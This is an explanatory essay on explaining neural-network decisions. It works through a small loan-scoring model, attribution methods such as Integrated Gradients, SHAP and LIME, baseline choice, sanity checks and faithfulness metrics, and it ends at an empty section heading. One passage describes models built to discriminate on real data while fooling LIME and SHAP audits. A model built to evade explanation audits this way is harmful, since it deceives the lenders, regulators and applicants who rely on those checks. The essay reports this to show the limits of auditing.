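# Explaining the decisions of deep neural networks, and why it is hard

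## What a neural network computes and what it means to explain its decision

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers into one or more other numbers. The list might hold the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, a sentence in coded form, or the entries in a credit file. Each item in the list is called an input feature. The output might be a score for each of ten kinds of object, or a single number that a bank compares with a threshold. Engineers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure sets its constants. A large modern network has billions of them.

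Lenders, hospitals and carmakers use such functions for decisions that matter to people, and very often neither the people affected nor the engineers can tell why the function produced a particular output. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to explain these outputs, but they disagree about what counts as an explanation. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, observe that lawyers, regulators, engineers and philosophers all call explainable AI important, but very few of them check what they are agreeing to.

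### Weighted sums, layers and training

A unit is the smallest working part of a neural network. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network with several layers is called deep.

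Without the ReLU or another nonlinear function between them, a hundred layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The ReLU outputs zero when a unit's total is negative, so each input switches some units off and leaves others on. As long as that pattern stays the same, the output is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. A different input can produce a different pattern, and with it different weights and a different constant.

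The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. They usually begin as random numbers. The training program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that error, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this step thousands or millions of times. No one writes a rule such as "whiskers suggest a cat". A parameter ends up at 0.37 because that value, combined with the values of all the others, kept the error low, and usually nothing more can be said about that parameter on its own.

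### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when its users, its makers or the people subject to its decisions cannot tell why it gives the outputs it gives. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity. In the first, a company or state deliberately keeps its method secret. In the second, the method is open, but the person affected lacks the technical training to understand it. The third comes from the character and scale of machine learning itself. A court order can end the first and an expert can make up for the second, but the third remains because neither makes the learned function simpler.

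A neural network can remain opaque even to someone who has every number in it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that practitioners understand those lines well enough to teach them. After training, they also have all the millions of weights and can compute any intermediate quantity. Yet they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the operations.

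Lillicrap and Kording argue that capable neural networks are hard to explain because what they compute is hard to compress. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for playing Go well, and a network that does so has to contain the game's complexity. They think much of what a capable network must contain is detail about the world, such as the facts that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and that this kind of detail can't be compressed. They leave open the possibility that someone will find a shorter description. Researchers have since traced parts of the computation inside some networks, but nobody has a full account of a large one.

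Language models can now attempt to go through a network's parameters one by one, which no person would have the patience to do. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's language model, every weight of small image-recognition networks as plain text, with no means of running them. Each network had about 125,000 parameters. Claude was good at arithmetic but much worse at identifying what the networks were for. It worked out from stored statistics that the training of some networks had stopped after about three steps. However, it described a network that classifies satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal pictures, and it labeled an output "frog" when that output depends on an internal pattern most active on trees. Ahmed also rearranged the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a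 well-known set of animal and vehicle pictures. Claude still picked out the outputs that belonged together, but it misinterpreted every pair of classes it tried to interpret, apparently because it relied on remembering their usual order.

These were mostly single runs with one language model, and there is evidence on the other side. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a study by Takehi and colleagues at MIT in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given only the raw weights of four small game-playing networks, named all four games without a list to choose from. Ahmed notes that the prompts in that experiment labelled the inputs (agent, obstacles, targets), which helps considerably. Size seems to matter too. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra could read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. So the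 limit on what language models can read from weights may well move. But naming the game a network plays does not explain why it made a particular move, and a person facing a network's decision wants an explanation of that particular decision.

### A loan model with seven parameters

To see which difficulties come from size and which do not, it helps to have a model with no size to speak of. Suppose that a lender looks at two things only: *a*, the number of credit accounts an applicant has open, and *m*, the number of payments she has missed. The lender computes the score

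S = h(a) − 2m, where h(a) = 2 ReLU(a) − 3 ReLU(a − 2),

and approves the application if S is at least 1.

Up to two accounts, a − 2 is not positive, so the second ReLU gives zero and h(a) = 2a, which reaches 4 at two accounts. Beyond that, h(a) = 2a − 3(a − 2) = 6 − a, so each further account lowers h(a) by 1.

| Open accounts, a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(a) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

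The model is invented, but a lender's records might well lead to one of this shape, because someone with a couple of accounts has shown that she can handle credit, while someone with a great many may be living on it. The model is also a neural network with one layer of three ReLU units followed by a weighted sum, since m is never negative and ReLU(m) therefore equals m. It has seven nonzero parameters: three input weights of 1, a bias of −2, and output weights of 2, −3 and −2.

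The applicant has six open accounts and one missed payment. Her h is 12 − 12 = 0, her score is 0 − 2 = −2, and the lender refuses her credit.

This model is fully transparent because the lender has published the formula, and anyone who can multiply can check the result. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts a model as simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect the whole of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. The loan model easily meets this definition, even though it is a neural network. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) argues that whether a model qualifies depends on whether it is simple enough, not on whether it is a linear regression or a neural network.

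The difficulty in explaining the refusal therefore lies in the notion of explanation. Her six accounts lowered her score by four points compared with someone who has two accounts, but did not lower it compared with someone who has none. Any attribution, meaning a division of the score among the input features, requires choosing which comparison to use.

### Local and global, post hoc and built-in

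A global explanation covers how a model treats every possible input. For the loan model, it is that the first two accounts add two points each, each later account subtracts one, each missed payment subtracts two, and a score of one or more is enough for approval. A local explanation covers a single case, or that case and those close to it. It can be accurate and still mislead anyone who applies it to cases it doesn't cover. For our applicant, another account would lower the score by one, but for someone with one account it would raise the score by two.

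With a seven-parameter model one can have both. With a large network, people usually fit a simpler model to its behaviour, either everywhere or around one case. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a trade-off between how many cases the simpler model covers, how simple it is, and how closely it matches the network. Improving one tends to worsen the others. They compare such approximations to Newtonian physics, which works very well for engineers as long as they know where it fails. A refused applicant who receives a local approximation generally does not know where it fails.

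Explanations also differ in where they come from. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates the question of how a model works from what else we can learn from the model. A built-in explanation answers the first question because it is part of the model's own computation, as the loan formula is. A post hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that wasn't built to supply one. Lipton warns that the division is not absolute. It is also separate from the one between global and local explanations. For example, a short list of rules that imitates an entire network is global and post hoc, and the line of arithmetic that gave our applicant −2 is local and built-in.

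### Three questions about one refusal

Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Explanations to Society*, imagine someone in the applicant's position and give her two questions, why the output happened and how it could have been different. Mittelstadt and colleagues add a worry that such a person is likely to have, whether the system is treating her fairly. In the words of our applicant:

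1. What in my file produced this?
2. What could I change?
3. Was it right to decide on that ground?

A good answer to one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others, as the loan model shows. The arithmetic above shows what the entries in the applicant's file contributed, but not which of them she can change. She can close an account, but she cannot undo a missed payment. Gilpin and colleagues make the same point with an applicant who might one day earn $1,000 more a month but has no control over her ethnicity. The loan applicant needs recourse, a change that she can make and that would reverse the decision. The formula also cannot settle whether a lender should hold open accounts against people. That requires a justification, which means reasons that show the decision to be acceptable, and the lender could have an excellent one or none at all with the same seven parameters.

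### "Why this and not that?"

Even the question of what produced the refusal is ambiguous. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to one another. The first finding he lists is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened instead of Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since her being hot would explain that just as well.

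A foil makes a decision easier to explain. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, without the wings or eyes. But the answer then depends on the foil, as it does for the loan model. Suppose the applicant's sister has two open accounts and one missed payment. Her score is 2 and she gets the loan. If the question is "why me and not my sister?", the answer is the number of accounts, and the missed payment is irrelevant.

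Suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused her this year after approving her last year. Last year she had five accounts and no missed payments, which gave her a score of 1. Since then she has opened an account and missed a payment, and either change alone would have led to a refusal. She would score 0 with six accounts and no missed payments, and −1 with five accounts and one missed payment. Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and are content with one or two. If the lender therefore mentioned only the new account, or only the missed payment, she could wrongly conclude that she would have got the loan without it.

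Not everyone accepts that all why-questions have a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some people simply want to know how a fact came about, typically out of curiosity. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruben, who thinks traditional theories of explanation can handle contrast. The dispute probably matters little for refused loan applicants, because they expected a loan, and Van Bouwel and Weber themselves say that people ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. But applicants will often not state the foil, and a program that has to answer them cannot default to "why refused and not approved?" because, as Miller notes, explaining why something happened rather than not happening means listing all its causes again.

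### Three senses of "meaningful"

A person asking for a meaningful explanation may want it to be true of the computation, to use concepts people have, or to be useful to them. Gilpin and colleagues say an explanation should meet the first two criteria by being both true to the model and understandable to humans. They warn that a simple linear model fitted to a network's inputs and outputs can give an appealing explanation that is not true to the network. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a statement of how the data would have had to differ to change the decision can be exactly correct but useless to the recipient if it does not bear on anything they care about.

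Even in the loan model, an explanation can have some of these qualities and lack others. A printout of the seven parameters is accurate, but most applicants would not understand it. "We refused you because you missed a payment" is easy to understand, but it suggests to the applicant that she would have got the loan with a clean record. That is false, since she would still have scored 0. A debt adviser who has never seen the formula but has watched many applications might tell her to keep two or three accounts open and miss no more than one payment. This advice always works, because the lowest score it allows is 1, but it does not describe how the lender decides, since a person with five accounts and a clean record also gets credit. One could also tell her, truthfully and in plain English, that her first two accounts added four points, the other four accounts removed them, and the missed payment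 subtracted another two. But that would not help her decide whether a lender ought to count open accounts against anyone.

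## Attribution methods that divide a decision among its inputs

The refused applicant first asked what in her file produced the refusal. Most software that tries to answer such questions computes an attribution, which assigns a number to each input feature. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) give an invented example of a model that estimates the probability that a borrower will default. Its average estimate is 0.4. For an applicant with an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults, the estimate is 0.8, which is over the lender's limit. The attribution divides the 0.4 difference from the average into +0.3 for the defaults, +0.2 for the income and −0.1 for the job.

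Someone has to choose how to divide a network's output among its inputs, because the network doesn't compute a separate contribution for each one. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME are four ways to do this, and the loan model is small enough to work through each by hand.

### The gradient

The gradient is the list of a function's slopes at one point. Each slope, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output f changes when the input feature xᵢ rises slightly and the others stay the same. Using a network's slopes as an attribution takes very little computation, because a single backward pass produces all of them. For an image, researchers usually colour each pixel by the size of its slope and call the result a saliency map.

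Our applicant has more than two accounts, so near her case the score is 6 − a − 2m. The gradient is therefore −1 per account and −2 per missed payment. These slopes correctly describe the effect of small changes to her file, but they don't divide her score among the inputs. People sometimes multiply each slope by its input's value, which here gives −6 for the accounts and −2 for the missed payment. These add up to −8, which matches neither her score of −2 nor the six-point gap between her and the best possible applicant.

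The slope is also zero wherever a function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes nothing to x, although x is the only input. The same problem arises if we explain the lender's yes or no instead of the score. The decision changes only when S reaches 1, so its slopes are zero for almost everyone.

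### Integrated Gradients

To get past the flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues average the slopes along a path. They choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the features being absent, and draw a straight line from it to the actual input x. The attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide for newcomers, describes the result as the function's cumulative sensitivity to the feature along the way. In practice a program computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line and takes the average.

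Suppose the baseline is an empty file, (0, 0). The line from there to (6, 1) consists of the points (6α, α). Over the first third of the line, the applicant has fewer than two accounts and the slope for accounts is 2. Over the other two thirds, it is −1. The average is 2 × ⅓ − 1 × ⅔ = 0, so the six accounts receive 6 × 0 = 0. The slope for missed payments is −2 along the whole line, so the missed payment receives −2. Halfway along, the calculation uses an applicant with three accounts and half a missed payment. No real applicant can have half a missed payment, but the formula for S still applies.

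The method has helped engineers find problems in their networks. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, as it should, but the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. The researchers found this suspicious and traced it to a flaw in the network's design. In both cases, people with access to the network could investigate the attributions further, which a loan applicant can't do.

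### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply his solution to models under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The input features are the members and the output is the winnings. One adds the features one at a time, notes how much the output changes when each arrives, and averages the changes over every possible order. As a formula, feature i receives

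φᵢ = Σ_T [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)],

where d is the number of features, T ranges over all the sets of features that leave out i, and v(T) is the output when only the features in T are present. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i.

The loan model's two features can be added to the baseline, an empty file, in two orders. In both orders, adding the six accounts leaves the score unchanged, and adding the missed payment lowers it from 0 to −2. The average changes are therefore 0 for the accounts and −2 for the missed payment, the same as with Integrated Gradients.

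With d features there are 2ᵈ sets to evaluate, which is infeasible beyond about twenty features, so programs usually evaluate only a sample. A more serious difficulty is that a network needs a number in every position, so someone has to define v(T), the output when some features are missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output over cases that share the known values. To make this average easier to compute, they assume that the features are independent, and the program fills each gap with values from other cases, regardless of the known values.

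The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose half the people in the lender's records have two accounts and no missed payments, and score 4, while the other half match our applicant, who scores −2. The average is 1, so SHAP has −3 to distribute. If the program fills gaps with values from anyone in the records, the accounts receive −2 and the missed payment −1. If it uses only people who share the known values, either input determines the other. Whichever is added first therefore receives the whole −3, and each averages −1.5 over the two orders. The missed payment receives an extra −0.5 only because it always occurs with six accounts in the records.

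Researchers disagree about which definition to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports that Janzing and colleagues want gaps filled regardless of the known values, because otherwise association is mistaken for influence. Aas and colleagues, writing about risk management, object that this tests the model on combinations that never occur. In our example, those combinations are six accounts with a clean record and two accounts with a missed payment. Janzing and colleagues seem right when the question is what the model did with our applicant's file, because the model subtracts two points for a missed payment regardless of who else has applied.

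### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, take a different approach with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A program makes many altered copies of the case, runs the network on each, and fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the results. It chooses the g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where z ranges over the copies, π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weights in g are the explanation.

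If the copies of our applicant's file have between four and eight accounts, the fit gives −1 per account and −2 per missed payment, the same as the gradient. If the copies are instead spread evenly from zero to six accounts, the best line through h(a) has a slope of −1/7, and the number of accounts looks almost irrelevant. The copies are also random, so two runs on the same case can differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

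LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's regression yields the Shapley values if each feature is either present or absent, there is no penalty, and a copy with k of its M features present has the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. LIME's original weights are a rule of thumb and don't generally yield Shapley values.

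### Completeness and linearity

Nobody has a list of correct attributions to check a method against. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would show whether an odd result came from the altered data, the network or the attribution method, so they started from axioms, properties that any good attribution should have.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the case and for the baseline. If the baseline is a set of inputs, their average output replaces f(x′). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness makes each attribution a share of a known total. This matters most when people use the output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum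 of theirs. This is convenient when several models vote on a case. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a related version, which says that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature should receive the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Axioms also seemed to offer a single right answer, because a set of them can rule out every method but one, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. For a given v, Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies completeness, linearity, equal treatment of interchangeable features, and zero attribution for features with no effect. Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line, is provably the only single-path method that always treats symmetric features alike.

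These two methods can disagree. Suppose two guarantors pledge 1 and 3, and a lender lends the smaller of the two amounts. Starting from zero, Integrated Gradients credits the whole loan to the guarantor who pledged 1, because her amount is the smaller one all along the straight line from zero to the two pledges. Shapley values give each guarantor half, because the lender lends nothing unless both pledge. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example in abstract form, concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

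No such conflict can arise in the loan model. The score is a function of accounts plus a function of missed payments, so a linear method attributes each function separately, and completeness determines the amounts. The accounts must receive h(6) minus the value of h at the baseline, and the missed payment must receive −2 times the difference in missed payments from the baseline. Every complete and linear method gives these same numbers for a given baseline.

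### The choice of baseline

A lender could use an empty file as the baseline, or the best applicant the model allows, who has two accounts and no missed payments. It could also use a set containing both.

| Baseline | Its score | Six accounts | One missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Half (0, 0), half (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

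The arithmetic is right each time, but the principal reason for the refusal changes from the missed payment to the accounts to a tie.

The empty file produces a particularly unhelpful answer. It attributes the refusal entirely to the missed payment, but without the missed payment she would score 0 and still be refused. The accounts receive zero because having six happens to be worth the same as having none, yet their number does matter, since with three fewer she would score 1 and get the loan. Bilodeau and colleagues found this kind of misreading in a study of clinical trials, where Shapley values close to zero were taken to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect. They also prove general limits on what complete and linear attributions can reveal about changes to the input.

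Sundararajan and colleagues nonetheless give the standard advice to choose a baseline that scores near zero and conveys no signal, which would favour the empty file, (0, 0). This makes sense for object recognition, where a black picture contains no object. But a person with no accounts is not a neutral applicant, and this lender would refuse her too. Comparing two refused people cannot explain why one of them was refused rather than approved. The baseline plays the role of the foil in Miller's account of contrastive explanation, so if an applicant wants to know why she didn't get the loan, the baseline should be someone who was approved.

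Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is not a fault if researchers state which one they used, since different baselines are used to answer different questions. That is fair for researchers, but an applicant who receives only the list of numbers cannot tell which question it is meant to answer.

### Why images and text are harder

A single pixel means little by itself, unlike an input such as an open account. A 100 by 100 picture has 10,000 pixels, and a cat's ear is a pattern of many pixels that can appear anywhere in the frame. LIME therefore groups neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels and keeps or blanks out each patch as a whole. This makes the explanation easier to read, but the choice of patches limits what can appear in it. The inputs to a language model are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's contribution depends on its neighbours,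 as in "not bad", where neither word expresses praise by itself.

Absence is also harder to represent. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope of every black pixel by zero, so a black cat's fur gets no credit however much the network relies on it. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. But the average of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is plain grey, and the network never saw a plain grey photograph in training either. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word.

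A network usually learns from whole photographs and sentences. If its output falls when a program blanks out part of a picture, the missing part may have mattered, or the network may be responding to a kind of picture that was not in its training data. The attribution cannot distinguish these possibilities unless the network was also trained on inputs with gaps. People can exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations do not reveal the discrimination.

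Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different texts, gradients take a lot of computation at that scale, and it is unclear whether to assign credit to tokens, phrases or documents.

### Testing saliency maps by randomising the network

For years researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be badly misleading. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. A map that depends on what the network learned should change. In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. This network could only guess on new pictures, so its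 maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer to mark the regions of a picture that count towards a label. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training or network.

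Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, its map still showed the outline of a bird. But the signs were scrambled, and the correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the comparison included them. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the visible outline to the method's multiplication by the input, which leaves the picture visible in the map. Sarpong and Commey list the method as having passed both tests, a more favourable assessment than the original paper's. They add that passing is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient.

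A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the pictures and the task. It used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to classify them by only one of the two. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. It passed the test, as did the plain gradient. A failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be partly due to the photographs.

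*Feature salience* (2026) compares five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, on pictures with and without watermarks and on pictures of varying lightness. It concludes that the explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. If so, an explanation that highlights a watermark is weak evidence that the network relies on it.

### How often methods disagree

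Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. The amount of disagreement depends on the methods, their settings and the data, but *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) also found substantial differences on credit data. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features over the whole data set, but their rankings of those eight were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.43, which could be chance with so few features). LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

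Sarpong and Commey argue that such a disagreement is informative about the model only if both methods use the same baseline, the same definition of absence and the same kind of altered copies. Results on the loan model support this. SHAP and Integrated Gradients always agree on it when they use the same baseline, but two runs of SHAP with different baselines disagree. Many of these settings are easy to overlook. For instance, the benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses 50 steps for Integrated Gradients, 200 background cases for SHAP and 1,000 altered copies for LIME, and it discards the signs of the attributions before comparing them.

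Attributions can depend on how a program records a number. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers kept a classifier fixed and grouped people's exact ages into bands. The predicted class changed in 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, depending on the set-up. But in 45% to 94% of cases, the SHAP attributions changed considerably while the prediction stayed the same. LIME's attributions shifted less relative to their own noise, but they were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers reran the method.

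## Faithfulness, or when an explanation is true of the model

If two attribution methods disagree about why a lender's model refused someone a loan, we may want to know which explanation is true of the model. Researchers call such an explanation faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, refer to the model's reasoning process instead of its behaviour. The difference matters when two programs give the same output for every input but compute it differently, for example by arithmetic and by looking up the answer in a table. Most tests of faithfulness use only outputs, so they can't distinguish such programs.

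### Faithful or merely plausible

A plausible explanation, meaning one that people find convincing, can still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program trained on human-written explanations to produce similar text about a network's decisions. The text will probably sound reasonable, but nothing in the training makes it true of the network. They are especially concerned about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because she has no reason to doubt it.

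Asking people to rate explanations therefore does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

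Researchers have nonetheless often compared explanations with what people consider good evidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) released *ERASER*, a collection of language tasks in which people had marked the passages, called rationales, that support each answer. A rationale shows what a person would rely on, but the network may have used something else. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that researchers treat human rationales as a gold standard even though an explanation that resembles them may do poorly on tests of faithfulness.

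Researchers can get a real standard of comparison by planting a shortcut. Bastings and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey describe, add telltale words to the training texts, confirm that the network relies on them, and check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. This tests faithfulness directly, but only for planted shortcuts.

### Tests that change the input

For an ordinary network, researchers usually change the input and compare the model's response with what the explanation implies should happen. Let s(x) be a score for the output being explained, with higher values meaning more support for that output. Our applicant wants her refusal explained, so we can use s = −S, which is 2 in her case.

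Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure called infidelity. If φ is a list of attributions and I is a change that someone subtracts from the input, then

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²],

where φ·I is the sum of each attribution times the change in its feature, and E is the average over the changes in the test. The attributions predict how much the score will fall, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. Lower is better.

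The choice of test can change which explanation of the same seven-parameter formula has the lower infidelity. Suppose φ is 1 per open account and 2 per missed payment, and the test removes either one account or the missed payment, with equal probability. Removing one account lowers the applicant's refusal score by 1, and removing the missed payment lowers it by 2, so the infidelity is 0. Now suppose the test removes either all six accounts or the missed payment. The attribution predicts a drop of 6 for the accounts, but the actual drop is 0 because h is the same for an empty file as for six accounts, so the infidelity rises to 18. An attribution of 0 per account and 2 per missed payment has an infidelity of 0 on this second test but 0.5 on the first.

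Two other measures, which *ERASER* introduced, apply to a rationale R, here a set of input features that someone gives as the reason:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

If R contains what the model needed, keeping only R should barely change the score, so a low sufficiency value is good, despite the name. If the model depended on R, removing R should lower the score a lot, so a high comprehensiveness value is good.

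A tester can remove words from a text by deleting them, but a loan file must have some number of accounts and missed payments, so she has to choose replacement values. Suppose she takes them from an empty file, (0, 0). Keeping only the missed payment gives (0, 1), which has a refusal score of 2, the same as before, so the missed payment's sufficiency is 0. Removing it gives (6, 0), which has a refusal score of 0, so its comprehensiveness is 2. The table also shows the results if she uses the best possible applicant, (2, 0).

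| Replacement values | Reason given | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Missed payments | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | Accounts | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | Missed payments | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | Accounts | 2 | 4 |

"Missed payments" ranks first on both measures when the baseline is an empty file, and "accounts" ranks first on both when it is the best applicant. This is the baseline problem again. An attribution that uses an empty file as its baseline will do well on a test that also uses an empty file, so a lender can't use such a test to choose a baseline.

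If a model has only two features, sufficiency and comprehensiveness always agree about which is the better reason, because keeping one means removing the other. With more features, the two measures can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features of each as the rationale.

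| Attributions to features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping just the two features it ranks highest gives a score of only 1. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

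### Removing features and retraining

These tests have the same weakness as attribution methods that blank out part of a photograph, since the score may fall only because the altered input is unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey discuss, address this by removing the highest-ranked features from all the data, training a new network, and comparing its accuracy with that of a network trained after removing the same number of features at random. If the attribution is good, removing its highest-ranked features should reduce accuracy much more than random removal does. The method takes a lot of computation because every test requires training new networks.

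Retraining removes one problem but introduces another, because the new network is not the one that needed explaining. Suppose again that half the lender's records show two accounts and no missed payments, and half show six accounts and one missed payment. If the lender deletes the missed payments and trains a new model, it can be just as accurate using only the number of accounts. The test would make missed payments look unimportant, even though the original model subtracts two points for each one.

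Records like these also limit how stable a faithful explanation can be. One model could decide by accounts alone and another by missed payments alone, and nothing in the records would favor either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for strongly correlated features, which good models can rank in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to the current model may therefore change when the lender retrains it, even if the applicants are the same and the attribution method is correct.

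Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several popular measures of faithfulness, and that the method that comes first on one measure is often last on another. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) concludes from earlier work that such measures can be statistically unreliable and that nobody should use faithfulness as the only criterion. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies a problem with tests that remove words in proportion to their attribution scores. Attribution methods spread their scores over the words in different ways, so these tests remove more information for some methods than for others. The paper proposes correcting for the expected loss of information.

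### What an attribution reveals about a change to the input

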